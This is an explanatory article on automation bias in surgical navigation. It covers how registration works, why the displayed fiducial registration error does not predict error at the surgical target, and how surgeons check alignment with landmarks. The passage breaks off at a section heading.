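# Automation bias in image-guided surgery and AI guidance during operations

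## How surgical navigation works and what automation bias is

Surgical navigation, or image-guided surgery, shows surgeons the position of their instruments on scans of the patient's body. A camera or magnetic sensor tracks the instrument, a computer finds the matching point on a CT or MRI scan, and a monitor displays that point while the surgeon operates. Neurosurgeons use navigation as standard for tumours inside the skull, and sinus, spine and joint surgeons use it too. Newer systems draw graphics over the surgeon's view, stop a drill at a planned boundary, or use artificial intelligence (AI) to label anatomy on live video.

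Surgical navigation systems are usually right, but when they are wrong, the screen often looks exactly the same. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, which leads the user to act on the aid's errors. For example, a surgeon might drill towards an artery because the monitor shows it a few millimetres from its true position.

### One operation from scan to screen

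In July 2025, surgeons at West China Hospital in Chengdu placed electrodes over the brain of a 29-year-old man who had lost the use of his hands after a spinal cord injury. The electrodes had to sit on the brain's outer membrane, above the fold that controls movement (the precentral gyrus) and the neighbouring fold that receives touch (the postcentral gyrus). *Perioperative management for invasive brain–computer interface implantation under surgical navigation* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the operation in enough detail to follow the navigation step by step.

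The day before surgery, the neurosurgeon stuck between five and eight fiducials to the man's head. A fiducial is a marker or landmark that staff can locate both on the scan and on the patient. The neurosurgeon placed them over firm bone, spread widely and away from the planned cut. The man then had a CT scan with the markers on. Until surgery he was not to touch them or sleep on them, and if one came loose he was to call a nurse and leave it alone. The whole method depends on each marker being at the same spot on his head in the operating room as it was in the scanner. Technicians merged the CT, which shows bone well, with an MRI, which shows the brain, into a single three-dimensional picture.

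Once the patient was asleep, the surgeon pinned his head in a clamp. Technicians attached a reference frame to the clamp and placed an infrared camera one to two metres away. The frame is a tracked marker, and the system measures the positions of instruments relative to it. A small movement of the camera or table therefore doesn't affect the readings, as long as the frame doesn't move relative to the skull.

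The next step was registration, which aligns the patient's body with the scan so that the system can match a point on the body to the same point on the scan. A technician touched the centre of each scalp marker with a tracked probe while an assistant clicked the same marker on the screen. After at least four such pairs, the system computed the alignment. In its simplest form, this means finding the single rotation and shift that bring the touched points as close as possible to the matching points on the scan. Many systems then display an accuracy figure, but it measures the fit at the markers, and the surgeon needs to know the fit at the surgical site. The Chengdu team checked the alignment by touching landmarks such as the bridge of the nose and the corners of the eyes and seeing whether the cursor landed on the same landmarks in the images.

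After that, the team navigated by pointing and looking at the screen. They did this before cutting the skin, after lifting the scalp, and before and after laying the electrodes. A surgeon who has only the screen cannot tell a good alignment from a bad one, but this team also found the two folds with electrical recordings, which did not depend on the scan. A CT the next day confirmed the position of the implant.

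Other teams do parts of this differently. According to *Automatic Image Registration Provides Superior Accuracy Compared with Surface Matching*, most commercial systems for brain surgery now register by surface matching, in which the computer fits the shape of the patient's face to the scan. Some hospitals scan the patient on the operating table and register automatically from that scan. In spine surgery, the surgeon attaches the reference frame directly to bone, often to one of the ridges that can be felt down the middle of the back, and then takes the scan, according to *Navigation Techniques in Endoscopic Spine Surgery*.

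Tracking also comes in two forms, optical and electromagnetic, which Tzelnick, Rampinelli and colleagues (2023) describe in *Skull-Base Surgery*. An optical system uses a pair of infrared cameras to find reflective spheres or small lights on the frame and the probe, and it fails when anything blocks the cameras' view. An electromagnetic system creates a magnetic field around the patient's head and locates sensors within it. It needs no line of sight, but large metal instruments can distort the field. Either kind may be off by up to a few millimetres, though the latest systems have achieved errors of less than one millimetre. At the skull base, where the carotid artery and the optic nerve lie close to the surgeon's path, an error of millimetres can lead to catastrophic bleeding.

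In all of these set-ups, the tracker measures the position of the probe relative to the frame, not the position of the brain or the artery. Registration then maps the probe's position onto the scan, which shows the anatomy as it was on the day of imaging. If the tracking or registration is wrong, or the anatomy has changed since the scan, the cursor appears in the wrong place but looks the same as it would in the right one.

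### Four kinds of guidance

Guidance systems differ in how many decisions they leave to the surgeon. Those that show only the position of a probe leave the most. The surgeon holds the probe against the tissue and sees its position on a monitor, as a cursor on cross-sections of the scan. The surgeon must still recognise the anatomy, judge how close the probe is to structures that could be injured, and choose what to do.

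An overlay consists of computer graphics drawn on the surgeon's view of the patient or on the endoscope video. Tzelnick and colleagues consider it a significant disadvantage of ordinary navigation that surgeons must mentally combine the monitor image with the surgical field. An overlay combines them for the surgeon, and it can show a tumour or vessel that is still beneath the surface. *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* (Eydis, 2026) reported that the US Food and Drug Administration granted such a system for joint surgery a classification for new types of device in July 2026. The system uses AI to build a three-dimensional model from the patient's MRI or CT and lays it over live video from inside the joint. With this direct view, the surgeon no longer makes the comparison between scan and patient that might have revealed a mismatch.

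Some systems also determine when a position is dangerous, and then warn the surgeon or stop the instrument. Tzelnick and colleagues describe a laboratory system that plays the sound of arterial flow when the path of a cutting tool enters a zone two millimetres wide around the carotid artery. Navigated control automatically stops a powered instrument when it reaches the border of a planned safe region, and researchers in Berlin and Leipzig have tested it on artificial skulls. A person marks the safe region on the scan beforehand, but the computer determines where to stop during the drilling. When a system has an alarm, a surgeon who doesn't hear it may conclude that there is nothing nearby to hit.

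AI labels on live video identify what a structure is. The software sorts the parts of each video image into categories such as vessel, bowel or instrument, and colours them in. It needs no scan or registration, so a knocked reference frame doesn't affect it. Its typical error is to misidentify a structure. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* describes such a system used during stomach surgery, with labels the surgeon could switch on and off. In one patient, dense scar tissue from an earlier perforation had made the edge of the colon hard to see on the ordinary monitor. The AI outlined the colon, and the surgeons divided the tissue beside it without burning the colon.

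That case shows both the value of AI labels and the main difficulty with them. A label helps most where surgeons cannot make out the anatomy, which is also where they are least able to tell whether the label is wrong. Few surgeons have faced this problem yet. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* reports a survey in which 79.2% of respondents said they never used AI tools during surgery, although 75.5% expressed confidence in relying on clinically validated ones.

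### Automation bias, complacency and justified trust

The idea of automation bias comes largely from research on aviation. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues defined it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024, *Michael is better than Mehmet*). It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on wrong advice from the aid.

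In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Mosier's collaborator Skitka adds to the second definition the condition that the person follows the advice without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. Under this condition, a surgeon who is misled by a wrong display has not shown automation bias if there was nothing to check it against.

Skitka measured both errors with 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the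 six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

On average, they guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating the aid does not explain their behavior. Believing that an aid is fallible does not by itself make people check it.

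A second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either type of error, and neither did printing "Verify" beside every instruction or telling students in training that they must verify. Teaching them explicitly about the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not change omission errors. The result for pairs is discouraging for surgery, where others in the operating room might serve as a second check. However, the second crew member in this experiment was busy with multiplication problems, so the comparison with an assistant surgeon is loose.

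These rates can't be applied directly to surgery. The participants were students, little was at stake, and the right answer was visible on the same screen. Surgeons have years of training and far more reason to be careful, but checking the navigation screen is much harder than reading a gauge, because blood, scar or tumour may hide the landmarks they would check it against.

People often confuse automation bias with complacency, which means failing to keep watch over an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Earlier researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately, and the review offered a single explanation of both in terms of attention. The distinction is still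 useful. A surgeon who is absorbed in stopping a bleed and does not re-check the alignment for an hour is complacent. If a surgeon touches a landmark, sees the cursor land four millimetres away from it and carries on by the screen, the error is automation bias, because the surgeon noticed the conflict but gave the automation too much weight.

Justified trust is reliance that fits the evidence. The surgeon has checked the display against an independent source, knows roughly how far that check applies, and stops relying on the display when something no longer matches it. People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore an aid that would have improved their work, which Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, following older research, call disuse. The outcome of an operation cannot show which of these occurred, because a surgeon who never checks will still do well whenever the guidance is right.

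Some features of surgery encourage too much trust in automated guidance. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points to time pressure and the apparent precision of numbers. A probability shown to two decimal places looks more certain than the data behind it may justify. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, consider automation bias particularly dangerous when the output is plausible but wrong. A cursor that is three millimetres off but still inside the skull looks plausible and alarms nobody, whereas everyone in the room would notice one two centimetres outside it.

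### Why sensible reliance can still cause harm

Automation bias does not justify distrusting surgical navigation in general. Tzelnick and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of endoscopic sinus surgery that linked image guidance to much lower odds of a major complication (odds ratio 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.75). Skitka's students also did better overall with their imperfect aid, scoring 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68 without it.

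In her figures, students who had the aid gave about 11 more correct responses than students who did not on the 88 events that it handled properly (83.03 against 71.85). Subtracting these scores from the overall scores shows that the aided students gave about 6 fewer correct responses on the 12 events where the aid failed, which leaves the average net gain of 5. If each error on those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the students would have been better off without the aid. This ratio is only rough, because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow. The harm from errors can vary far more in an operation, where most small inaccuracies are harmless but one may open an artery.

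A similar calculation applies to every check a surgeon could make. Let *p* be the chance that the guidance is off by a harmful amount, *d* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the harm from acting on it, and *c* the burden of checking, in time and distraction. The check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. With a good system, *p* is very small, so skipping a check may well be sensible.

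*p* is not constant. It jumps when somebody leans on the reference frame, and the monitor may show no change. Experience is also a poor guide, because a surgeon can skip the same check in a hundred operations without encountering the failure it would have caught. When the failure does happen, one patient suffers all the harm, and the surgeon can't put back bone that the drill has removed.

### How the guidance goes wrong

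Five kinds of failure account for most of the ways in which guidance can mislead a surgeon:

- Bad registration: the alignment is wrong from the start, for instance because padding or headphones in the scanner pushed the skin under the markers out of place, a cause that *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality* mentions.
- Drift: the alignment was good at first and the system loses it later, for example because someone has knocked the reference frame.
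- Changed tissue: the scan no longer matches the patient, because the surgeon has removed something or because the organ has moved, as the brain does during surgery.
- Software fault: the program puts the instrument or the anatomy in the wrong place although the measurements and the alignment are sound.
- AI misrecognition: the model gives a structure the wrong label or none, which can happen, as Hashimoto and colleagues warn, even in a model with excellent average accuracy.

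An error in the alignment leads to a misplaced screw or implant unless the system or the operator catches it, and the surgeon remains legally and ethically responsible either way. Cho et al. (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, observe that experienced surgeons recognise subtle misalignments and compensate for them, whereas current surgical robots typically carry out the plan without independently testing the registration. Each step of a guided operation therefore raises the questions of how the guidance can fail, whether the failure is noticeable, and what the surgeon does about it.

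## Registering the patient and reading the accuracy figure

Registration is the first step at which a guided operation can go wrong, and a mistake here affects every position the monitor shows afterwards. The system then displays an accuracy figure. A low figure of the usual kind does not indicate that the guidance will be accurate in the patient, although it is natural to read it that way, because of how the computer calculates the alignment.

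### Matching points

Touching the markers and clicking them on the screen, as the team in Chengdu did, produces two lists of positions, one in the coordinates of the scan and one in those of the operating room. The computer then looks for the rotation and shift that best match the lists. Engineers call this combination a rigid transformation, because it leaves the distances between points unchanged. As Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, explains it, the calculation comes down to four steps:

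1. Work out the centre of each list (the average position of its points) and measure every point from the centre of its own list.
2. Find the rotation that brings the two centred lists closest together, meaning that the sum of the squared distances between paired points is as small as possible. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the answer directly.
3. Rule out mirror images. When the markers lie almost in a plane, a reflection can fit them slightly better than any true rotation, but it would put the rest of the anatomy on the wrong side.
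4. Find the shift that moves the rotated centre of the first list onto the centre of the second.

The system then applies the same rotation and shift to everything else, including the tumour and the tip of the probe. Three markers are enough, provided they don't lie in a straight line.

Squaring the distances makes sense because the least-squares alignment is also the most probable one if the errors in locating the markers are independent, follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and are equally large on average in every direction and at every marker. Several of the results below depend on the same conditions, which real operations meet only roughly.

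Surgeons can register the patient using anatomical landmarks, adhesive markers or markers screwed into the skull. Landmarks such as the corners of the eyes need no preparation, but they are hard to pinpoint, and *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration* adds that the head has few of them, all around the ears, eyes and nose. Adhesive markers can go almost anywhere on the scalp but require an extra scan. Skull markers are the most accurate because bone doesn't shift as skin does, but the patient needs a small procedure under local anaesthetic beforehand. Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023), who reviewed 113 studies in *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, still regard them as the gold standard.

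### Matching surfaces

Surface matching uses no markers. Storz instructs users of its Nav1 Pico system to trace the shape of a pair of glasses or a figure of eight around the patient's eyes with the probe, then the bridge of the nose. They should press as lightly as possible, since a dent in the skin would not appear on the scan. Other systems sweep a laser over the face and record the reflections.

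The computer now has a cloud of points from the skin, but it still has to match them to points on the scan. The most popular method, iterative closest point, pairs each traced point with the nearest point on the scanned skin as a first guess, calculates the best rigid transformation for those pairs, and repeats the process with new pairs until the fit stops improving. The result depends heavily on the shape of the surface. The nose and eye sockets constrain the fit, whereas points traced on a smooth forehead can slide along it without making the fit much worse. According to Taleb and colleagues, the method isn't feasible when the patient lies face down.

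Registration also tends to be less accurate when less of the surface is exposed. *Toward surface-based registration of a virtual preoperative cutting guide onto the mandible* (2026) compared three levels of exposure of the lower jaw, measuring the error at the same 30 anatomical targets each time. The median error was 4.05 mm with the jaw fully exposed, 6.10 mm with only the teeth and the nearby surface, and 7.10 mm with the teeth alone, where the worst target was off by 12.05 mm. Jaw surgeons rarely want to expose more bone than they have to, so full exposure is the least attractive option in practice despite being the most accurate.

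Augmented-reality headsets allow a third method, in which the user drags a three-dimensional model by hand until it appears to line up with the patient. Thabit, Benmahdjoub and colleagues (2026) offer both this method and point matching in *SurgNavAR*, and consider point matching more direct and less dependent on the user. Their system reached a registration accuracy of 3 mm on models of the body.

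### Three errors and two formulas

Researchers had no agreed vocabulary for these errors until the 1990s, when Fitzpatrick and his colleagues at Vanderbilt University introduced the three terms that the field now uses:

- Fiducial localization error (FLE) is the error made in locating a fiducial on the scan or on the patient. An assistant who clicks slightly beside the centre of a marker contributes to it, and so does a marker that has moved with the skin.
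- Fiducial registration error (FRE) is the mismatch left at the fiducials after registration. The computer measures the remaining distance at each fiducial, averages the squares and takes the square root. This is the usual accuracy figure on the screen.
- Target registration error (TRE) is the error at the place where the surgeon is operating. It is what matters to the patient, and during surgery it is usually unknown.

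Two formulas link the three errors. The first gives the expected FRE:

mean FRE² = (1 − 2/*N*) × mean FLE²

*N* is the number of fiducials. "Mean" means the average over many repetitions of the same registration, each with new random errors. The FLE here combines the errors in locating the fiducials on the scan and on the patient.

The factor 1 − 2/*N* comes from counting errors and adjustable numbers. Each fiducial has three coordinates, so *N* fiducials contribute 3*N* errors. A rigid transformation has six adjustable numbers, three for rotation and three for shift, and the computer adjusts all six to make the mismatch as small as possible. This absorbs six of the 3*N* errors, on average, and leaves a fraction (3*N* − 6)/3*N*, which equals 1 − 2/*N*. The absorbed errors no longer appear in the FRE, but they rotate and shift the whole alignment, which puts the cursor in the wrong place at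 the target.

The second formula gives the expected error at a target:

mean TRE² ≈ (mean FLE²/*N*) × (1 + ⅓ × (*d*₁²/*f*₁² + *d*₂²/*f*₂² + *d*₃²/*f*₃²))

The subscripts refer to the principal axes, three perpendicular lines through the centre of the fiducials that follow the directions in which the fiducials are most and least spread out. For each axis, *d* is the distance from the target to the axis, and *f* is the root-mean-square distance of the fiducials from the same axis. The 1 in the brackets stands for the error in the shift, which is the same everywhere. The fractions stand for the error in the rotation, which grows with distance from the centre.

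Only the formula for expected TRE includes the arrangement of the fiducials, so spreading them out or bunching them together changes the expected TRE a great deal without changing the expected FRE.

### A worked example

With six fiducials on the front of the head and an FLE of 2 mm, the mean FRE² is (1 − 2/6) × 4 = 2.67, so the expected FRE is its square root, 1.63 mm. For a target at the centre of the fiducials, every *d* is zero, so the mean TRE² is 4/6 and the expected TRE is 0.82 mm.

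A target 100 mm straight behind that centre lies on the front-to-back axis, so *d* is zero for that axis and 100 mm for the other two. If *f* is 40 mm on those two, each fraction is 100²/40² = 6.25. The bracket becomes 1 + ⅓ × 12.5 = 5.17, and the expected TRE is 1.86 mm. The screen would show about 1.6 mm whether the surgeon was working at the centre of the markers or deep in the head.

The error in an individual patient can also be larger than the expected TRE of 1.86 mm. *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) extended the formula from an average to a full distribution. In this example, the error at the deep target would exceed 2 mm in about three registrations out of ten. Taleb and colleagues put the limit of acceptable error at 2 mm for operations that guide an instrument to a point in the brain, and at 0.5 mm for cochlear implants.

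Changing the number of fiducials, with the same FLE and the same spread, gives these expected values:

| Fiducials | FRE | TRE at the centre | TRE 100 mm behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.41 mm | 1.00 mm | 2.27 mm |
| 6 | 1.63 mm | 0.82 mm | 1.86 mm |
| 10 | 1.79 mm | 0.63 mm | 1.44 mm |

Adding fiducials improves the guidance but makes the displayed accuracy figure worse. With only four fiducials, the six adjustable numbers in the registration can absorb half of the squared error, so the fit looks good partly because there are so few points to fit. A hospital that judged its staff by the displayed figure would therefore reward them for using fewer fiducials.

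The spread of the fiducials has an even larger effect. If the six fiducials sat closer together, so that *f* was 20 mm instead of 40 mm, the expected TRE at the deep target would rise from 1.86 to 3.43 mm, but the expected FRE would still be 1.63 mm.

### When all the markers move together

The formulas assume that the errors at different markers are independent. Suppose instead that the whole scalp has slid 3 mm to the left since the scan, taking every marker with it. The computer first measures each marker's position from the centre of its set of markers. That centre has also moved 3 mm, so the slide doesn't change the centred positions. The computer therefore finds the same rotation and leaves the same mismatch at every marker, but the final shift differs by 3 mm.

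The FRE is unchanged, but every position on the screen is now off by 3 mm, in addition to the random errors. In the six-marker example, the expected TRE rises from 0.82 to 3.11 mm at the centre and from 1.86 to 3.53 mm at the deep target. If the scalp and its markers turned by two degrees around their centre, the FRE would again stay the same, but a target 100 mm from the axis would be off by another 3.5 mm.

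Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021), in *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, simulated a milder version of this. They added the same small random offset to all the markers in each of 201 registrations, and the average TRE rose while the FRE stayed about the same. They point out that a badly calibrated probe has this effect because its error enters the position of every marker. Skin can have the same effect, and *Probe versus microscope* advises caution with adhesive markers because the skin changes with the patient's hydration and with muscle-relaxing drugs. Skin seldom moves as one piece, so the FRE will usually include part of the error, but not the part shared by all the markers, however carefully the technician touches them.

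### Why a low figure does not predict an accurate operation

Even without a shared shift, a lower figure than usual is no reason to expect a smaller error at the target. Fitzpatrick (2009), in *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, proved this for a given system with a given level of normally distributed FLE. The proof uses a first-order approximation, which neglects terms that are tiny when the errors are small compared with the distances between markers. It covers every measure of how well the fiducials fit, so combining the individual mismatches differently would not help predict the error at the target. He also ran computer simulations without the approximation and again found no correlation.

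This is because the transformation absorbs six of the random errors, which move the target, and leaves the rest as FRE. When the errors are independent, normal and equal in all directions, the absorbed and remaining parts are statistically independent, so knowing the FRE doesn't help predict the error at the target. In one simulation that Fitzpatrick describes, with four fiducials on top of the head, a target near the skull base and an FLE of 1 mm, the correlation between the FRE and the target error over 100,000 registrations was 0.004.

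In the six-marker example, chance alone would put the displayed FRE between about 1.1 and 2.2 mm in nine registrations out of ten. A reading of 1.1 mm does not mean the surgeon can cut closer to an artery than at a reading of 2.2 mm. A team that repeats the registration until the figure drops has no reason to expect a smaller error at the target.

The two errors do go together when the FLE varies. A careful team with good markers has a low FLE, which lowers both the average FRE and the average TRE. Fitzpatrick suggests that this is why people expect the two errors to be correlated. When he superimposed simulations with FLEs of 2, 4, 6 and 8 mm, a correlation appeared that was absent within each of them. This is also the weakest point in applying his proof to real operations, because if the FLE varies a lot between patients, say because some have swollen skin or some technicians are in a hurry,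 then a low FRE is some evidence of a good registration.

Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues (2009), in *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery*, tested how much evidence the accuracy figure provides, using data from 12 patients who had brain surgery with navigation. A neurosurgeon located landmarks on each patient's MRI and then touched them on the patient. In the laboratory, the researchers generated 612 scenarios by setting aside one landmark as the target and registering with the rest, which let them measure the target registration error (TRE).

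The FLE ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 mm on the images and from 1.6 to 3.0 mm on the patients, so the 2 mm in the worked example is somewhat optimistic. Despite this variation, the correlation between FRE and TRE was only 0.19, which means that differences in FRE account for about 4% of the variation in TRE. The averages were close, at 3.9 mm for FRE and 4.1 mm for TRE, so a hospital that looked only at averages would conclude that the displayed figure was about right. In the worst scenario, however, FRE and TRE differed by 5.5 mm.

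The study is small, and its 612 scenarios reuse the landmarks of the same 12 people. The targets were landmarks that the surgeon could touch, and locating them added some error to the measured TRE. A tumour will often lie further from the fiducials than these landmarks do, so the FRE is probably no better a guide to the error there than it was in the study.

### What a very large figure reveals

The FRE does catch gross mistakes. If the assistant clicks the wrong marker, or someone has put a loose marker back in the wrong place, the marker positions are no longer consistent with each other and the FRE rises sharply. Fitzpatrick compares the FRE to a sentinel. A figure much larger than usual is a warning that a marker has moved or the system is broken, but one much smaller than usual means no more than a normal one.

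In the six-marker example, if one marker is 10 mm out of place, the expected FRE rises from 1.63 to about 3.7 mm, well outside the normal range, and the expected TRE at the deep target rises from 1.86 to about 4.2 mm. A team that stopped on seeing that FRE would avoid a dangerous error. If the marker is only 3 mm out of place, the FRE rises to about 1.9 mm, which nobody could tell from ordinary variation, but the expected TRE at the deep target also rises only slightly, to about 2.2 mm. The FRE is therefore a reasonable warning of a single bad marker. It doesn't warn of a 3 mm slide of the whole scalp, which does more harm than the single 3 mm error but leaves the FRE within its normal range.

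To use the figure this way, a team has to know what value is usual for its own system and number of markers. Fixed limits do not account for either. *Accuracy and Precision of a Surgical Navigation System* (2017) reports that values below 1 to 2 mm count as a successful registration, but cautions that such a value is not the accuracy at the target. With a limit of 1.5 mm, the average registration with ten markers in the example above would fail, and the average one with four would pass.

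When the figure is high, deleting the marker with the largest mismatch always makes the fit look better, but it can make the registration less accurate. In Fitzpatrick's simulation of 1,000 registrations, deletion raised the average TRE because the calculation lost a marker that was usually no worse than the others. He concedes that nobody has proved this in general, and the simulation assumes ordinary random errors, so it doesn't cover a marker that has really moved. Some systems still encourage deletion. In Fitzpatrick's screenshots, for example, Medtronic's StealthStation labels the worst marker "Marginal". It is safer to touch the suspect marker again, and to leave it out only if there is some reason besides the mismatch to think that it has moved.

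### Where to put the fiducials

A surgeon has little control over the random error in touching a marker but a lot over how the markers are arranged. In 2001, Fitzpatrick's group published the TRE formula in a neurosurgery journal with pictures of good and bad placements. The neurosurgeon Gene Barnett, reviewing the article, wrote that it was no wonder surgeons "want to believe that what they see is what they get". The advice on placement consists of four rules, each following from a term in the formula.

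The first rule is to avoid placing fiducials in a straight line. If they are nearly in a line, their distance *f* from it is close to zero, and the error becomes very large for any target away from the line because little prevents the scan from rotating around it. Thompson and colleagues note that such an arrangement can produce a low FRE together with an extreme TRE. The rule does not extend to flat arrangements, although many people apply it to them. In Fitzpatrick's comparison, four fiducials in a square did at least as well as four in a tetrahedron with sides of the same length.

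The other rules are to use more fiducials, which increases *N*; to spread them far apart, which increases *f* without requiring extra markers; and to centre them on the target, which reduces *d*. *Neuronavigation. Principles. Surgical technique* recommends at least six skin markers and ideally 12 to 15, at different heights on the head. The returns diminish, since going from four markers to ten cuts the expected TRE by 37%, but adding another six cuts it by only 21%.

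The patient's position often makes the last rule hard to follow. Landmarks on the face surround a target behind the nose quite well, but they are all on one side of a tumour at the back of the head, and the team may not be able to reach them when the patient is face down. Adhesive markers around the planned opening solve this as long as the skin stays as it was on the scan. The AO Foundation, which publishes guidance for surgeons who treat bone injuries, therefore reserves skin markers mainly for later corrections, once the swelling has gone. Its guidance adds, from its author's experience, that a CT more than 24 to 48 hours old will not give an accurate registration.

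Markers fixed to bone don't shift together when the skin moves, and they make the accuracy more predictable. The error depends almost entirely on how well the team can locate the markers, so engineers can measure it on a model or on earlier patients and expect it to hold for the next patient. Fitzpatrick's group used such markers in the Acustar system, which achieved a mean error below 1 mm in a trial on 102 patients in 1994 and 1995. Johnson & Johnson cancelled the product six days after US regulators cleared it, for what Fitzpatrick believes were business reasons.

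### What systems display now

The fit at the markers, or fiducial registration error (FRE), is still commonly reported. *BrainStereo* describes an open-source tool for planning brain operations with a rigid frame bolted to the head. The tool shows the mismatch at four points as the user selects them, and lets the user adjust them when it exceeds 1 mm. The paper then compares its average mismatch of 0.56 mm with the "registration accuracies" of other tools. However, *Registration Metrics*, a page of course notes for MPHY0026 at University College London, advises students never to quote an FRE as the accuracy of a system. A rigid frame is a favourable case, because the points on it can't slide as skin does.

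For surface matching, the Storz system shows the traced points in blue on a three-dimensional model of the head, next to a status line. The user can see whether the points follow the model's skin. This is more informative than a single number because it shows where the fit is poor, though only at the surface. The manual requires the user to check the registration even after the system has accepted it.

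Some systems also estimate the error away from the markers. The StealthStation in Fitzpatrick's screenshots outlines the region where it predicts a given accuracy, which shows, as a single figure can't, that the guidance gets worse with distance. In his demonstration on a model head, however, the region shrank when he mislocated one marker and grew again when he corrected it. If the software calculates the region from that day's fit, the region has the same weakness as the FRE and will look reassuringly large when the markers have shifted together. For the current model, Medtronic's *StealthStation S8 Cranial DBS and Stereotaxy Pocket Guide* lists an optional "predicted error metric" for operations with a head frame. It also gives a mean error of 2.0 mm or less for the whole system, which the company measured on a model under what it considers worst-case conditions. That figure describes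 the equipment and can't include changes to a particular patient's skin since the scan.

A better prediction would need a good estimate of the FLE, which can be calculated from the first formula. Fitzpatrick recommends repeating the registration many times under the conditions of the planned procedure, averaging the squared FREs, multiplying by *N*/(*N* − 2) and taking the square root. With six markers and a mean FRE² of 2.67 mm², for instance, the FLE is 2 mm. Entering this value in the second formula gives the expected TRE at any target. The average over many registrations is therefore useful, unlike the figure from a single one.

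Such predictions are still a poor guide to the error in an individual patient. Shamir and colleagues calculated the predicted TRE in their 612 scenarios and found a correlation of 0.37 with the measured TRE. This was better than the 0.19 for FRE but still low, and in the worst case the prediction was off by 7.3 mm. One reason may be that real errors don't have the form the formula assumes. *Estimating FLEimage distributions of manual fiducial localization in CT images* observes that researchers usually test these prediction methods in simulations, where the assumptions hold by construction.

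It is also unclear how much a more accurate error estimate would change what surgeons do. Thompson and colleagues had students play a game in which they registered a scan, chose a safety margin and destroyed a simulated tumour. Students gained points for removing the whole tumour and lost points for destroying healthy tissue. They scored highest when they saw the true target registration error (TRE), which no real system can provide. Showing them the fiducial registration error (FRE), the expected TRE or other statistics made no clear difference. With 20 attempts per condition, none of the comparisons reached statistical significance.

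Some researchers propose replacing the accuracy figure with a map of uncertainty drawn over the anatomy. The map has to come from a model of the errors, because surgeons can measure the target registration error (TRE) directly only where they know the true position, which in the operating room means at landmarks they can recognise.

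## Checking the alignment before the first cut

The accuracy figure is a poor guide to the error at the target, so surgeons usually judge the registration with a landmark check. The surgeon touches the tracked probe to a recognisable point on the patient, such as the inner corner of an eye, and looks at where the cursor appears on the scan. The distance between the cursor and that same point on the scan is an estimate of the target registration error (TRE) there.

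According to *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration*, most teams in routine practice either point at landmarks in this way or rely on the system's predicted accuracy. Relying on the prediction is hard to defend, because *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration* found no correlation between the system's estimate and the true error in brain surgery. The errors are also large enough to be worth checking for. The same researchers had earlier measured average errors of 2.5 mm with adhesive markers and 5.0 mm with surface matching, and newer systems were no more accurate.

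### Choosing what to touch

Condino, Cutolo and colleagues (2023), in *Registration Sanity Check for AR-guided Surgical Interventions*, recommend touching at least three landmarks that aren't in a straight line, preferably close to where the surgeon will operate. They also recommend repeating the check several times during the operation, as the US Food and Drug Administration advised in 2017. In practice, they write, surgeons usually check a single point once, immediately after registration. Unambiguous landmarks are hard to find, and every repetition lengthens the operation.

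Some hospitals require more checks. *Electromagnetic navigation-guided TOES for parapharyngeal tumors* describes a protocol for removing tumours from the space beside the throat. Two doctors first independently compare the three-dimensional model with the original scans, paying particular attention to the internal carotid artery. This catches an artery shown in the wrong place in the model, which a landmark check would miss because the registration can still be perfect. The team then repeats the registration until the system's reported error stays below 2.5 mm. Finally, the team must test the alignment itself with a two-stage landmark check before anyone removes tissue.

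A landmark is only useful for this check if it is independent of the registration. If the surgeon touches a marker that the computer has already used for the registration, the check mostly measures the fit at the markers again. The check in *Intraoperative Computed Tomography, Ultrasound, and Augmented Reality in Mesial Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* therefore uses artificial landmarks left out of the registration.

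Checking against an adhesive marker left out of the alignment can miss an error inside the skull. If the whole scalp has slid since the scan, the marker has slid with it, and the cursor will still land on it exactly. A tooth or a bony edge would expose the slide. In patients who have had brain surgery before, the rim of an old drill hole also gives a sharp bony landmark, and *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* describes using one.

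The error from a bent probe can stay hidden in the same way, as long as the surgeon checks with the same probe at the same angle. It appears when the surgeon switches instruments. Turning the probe, or repeating the check with the instrument that the surgeon will use to operate, would reveal it.

### Errors that a landmark check misses

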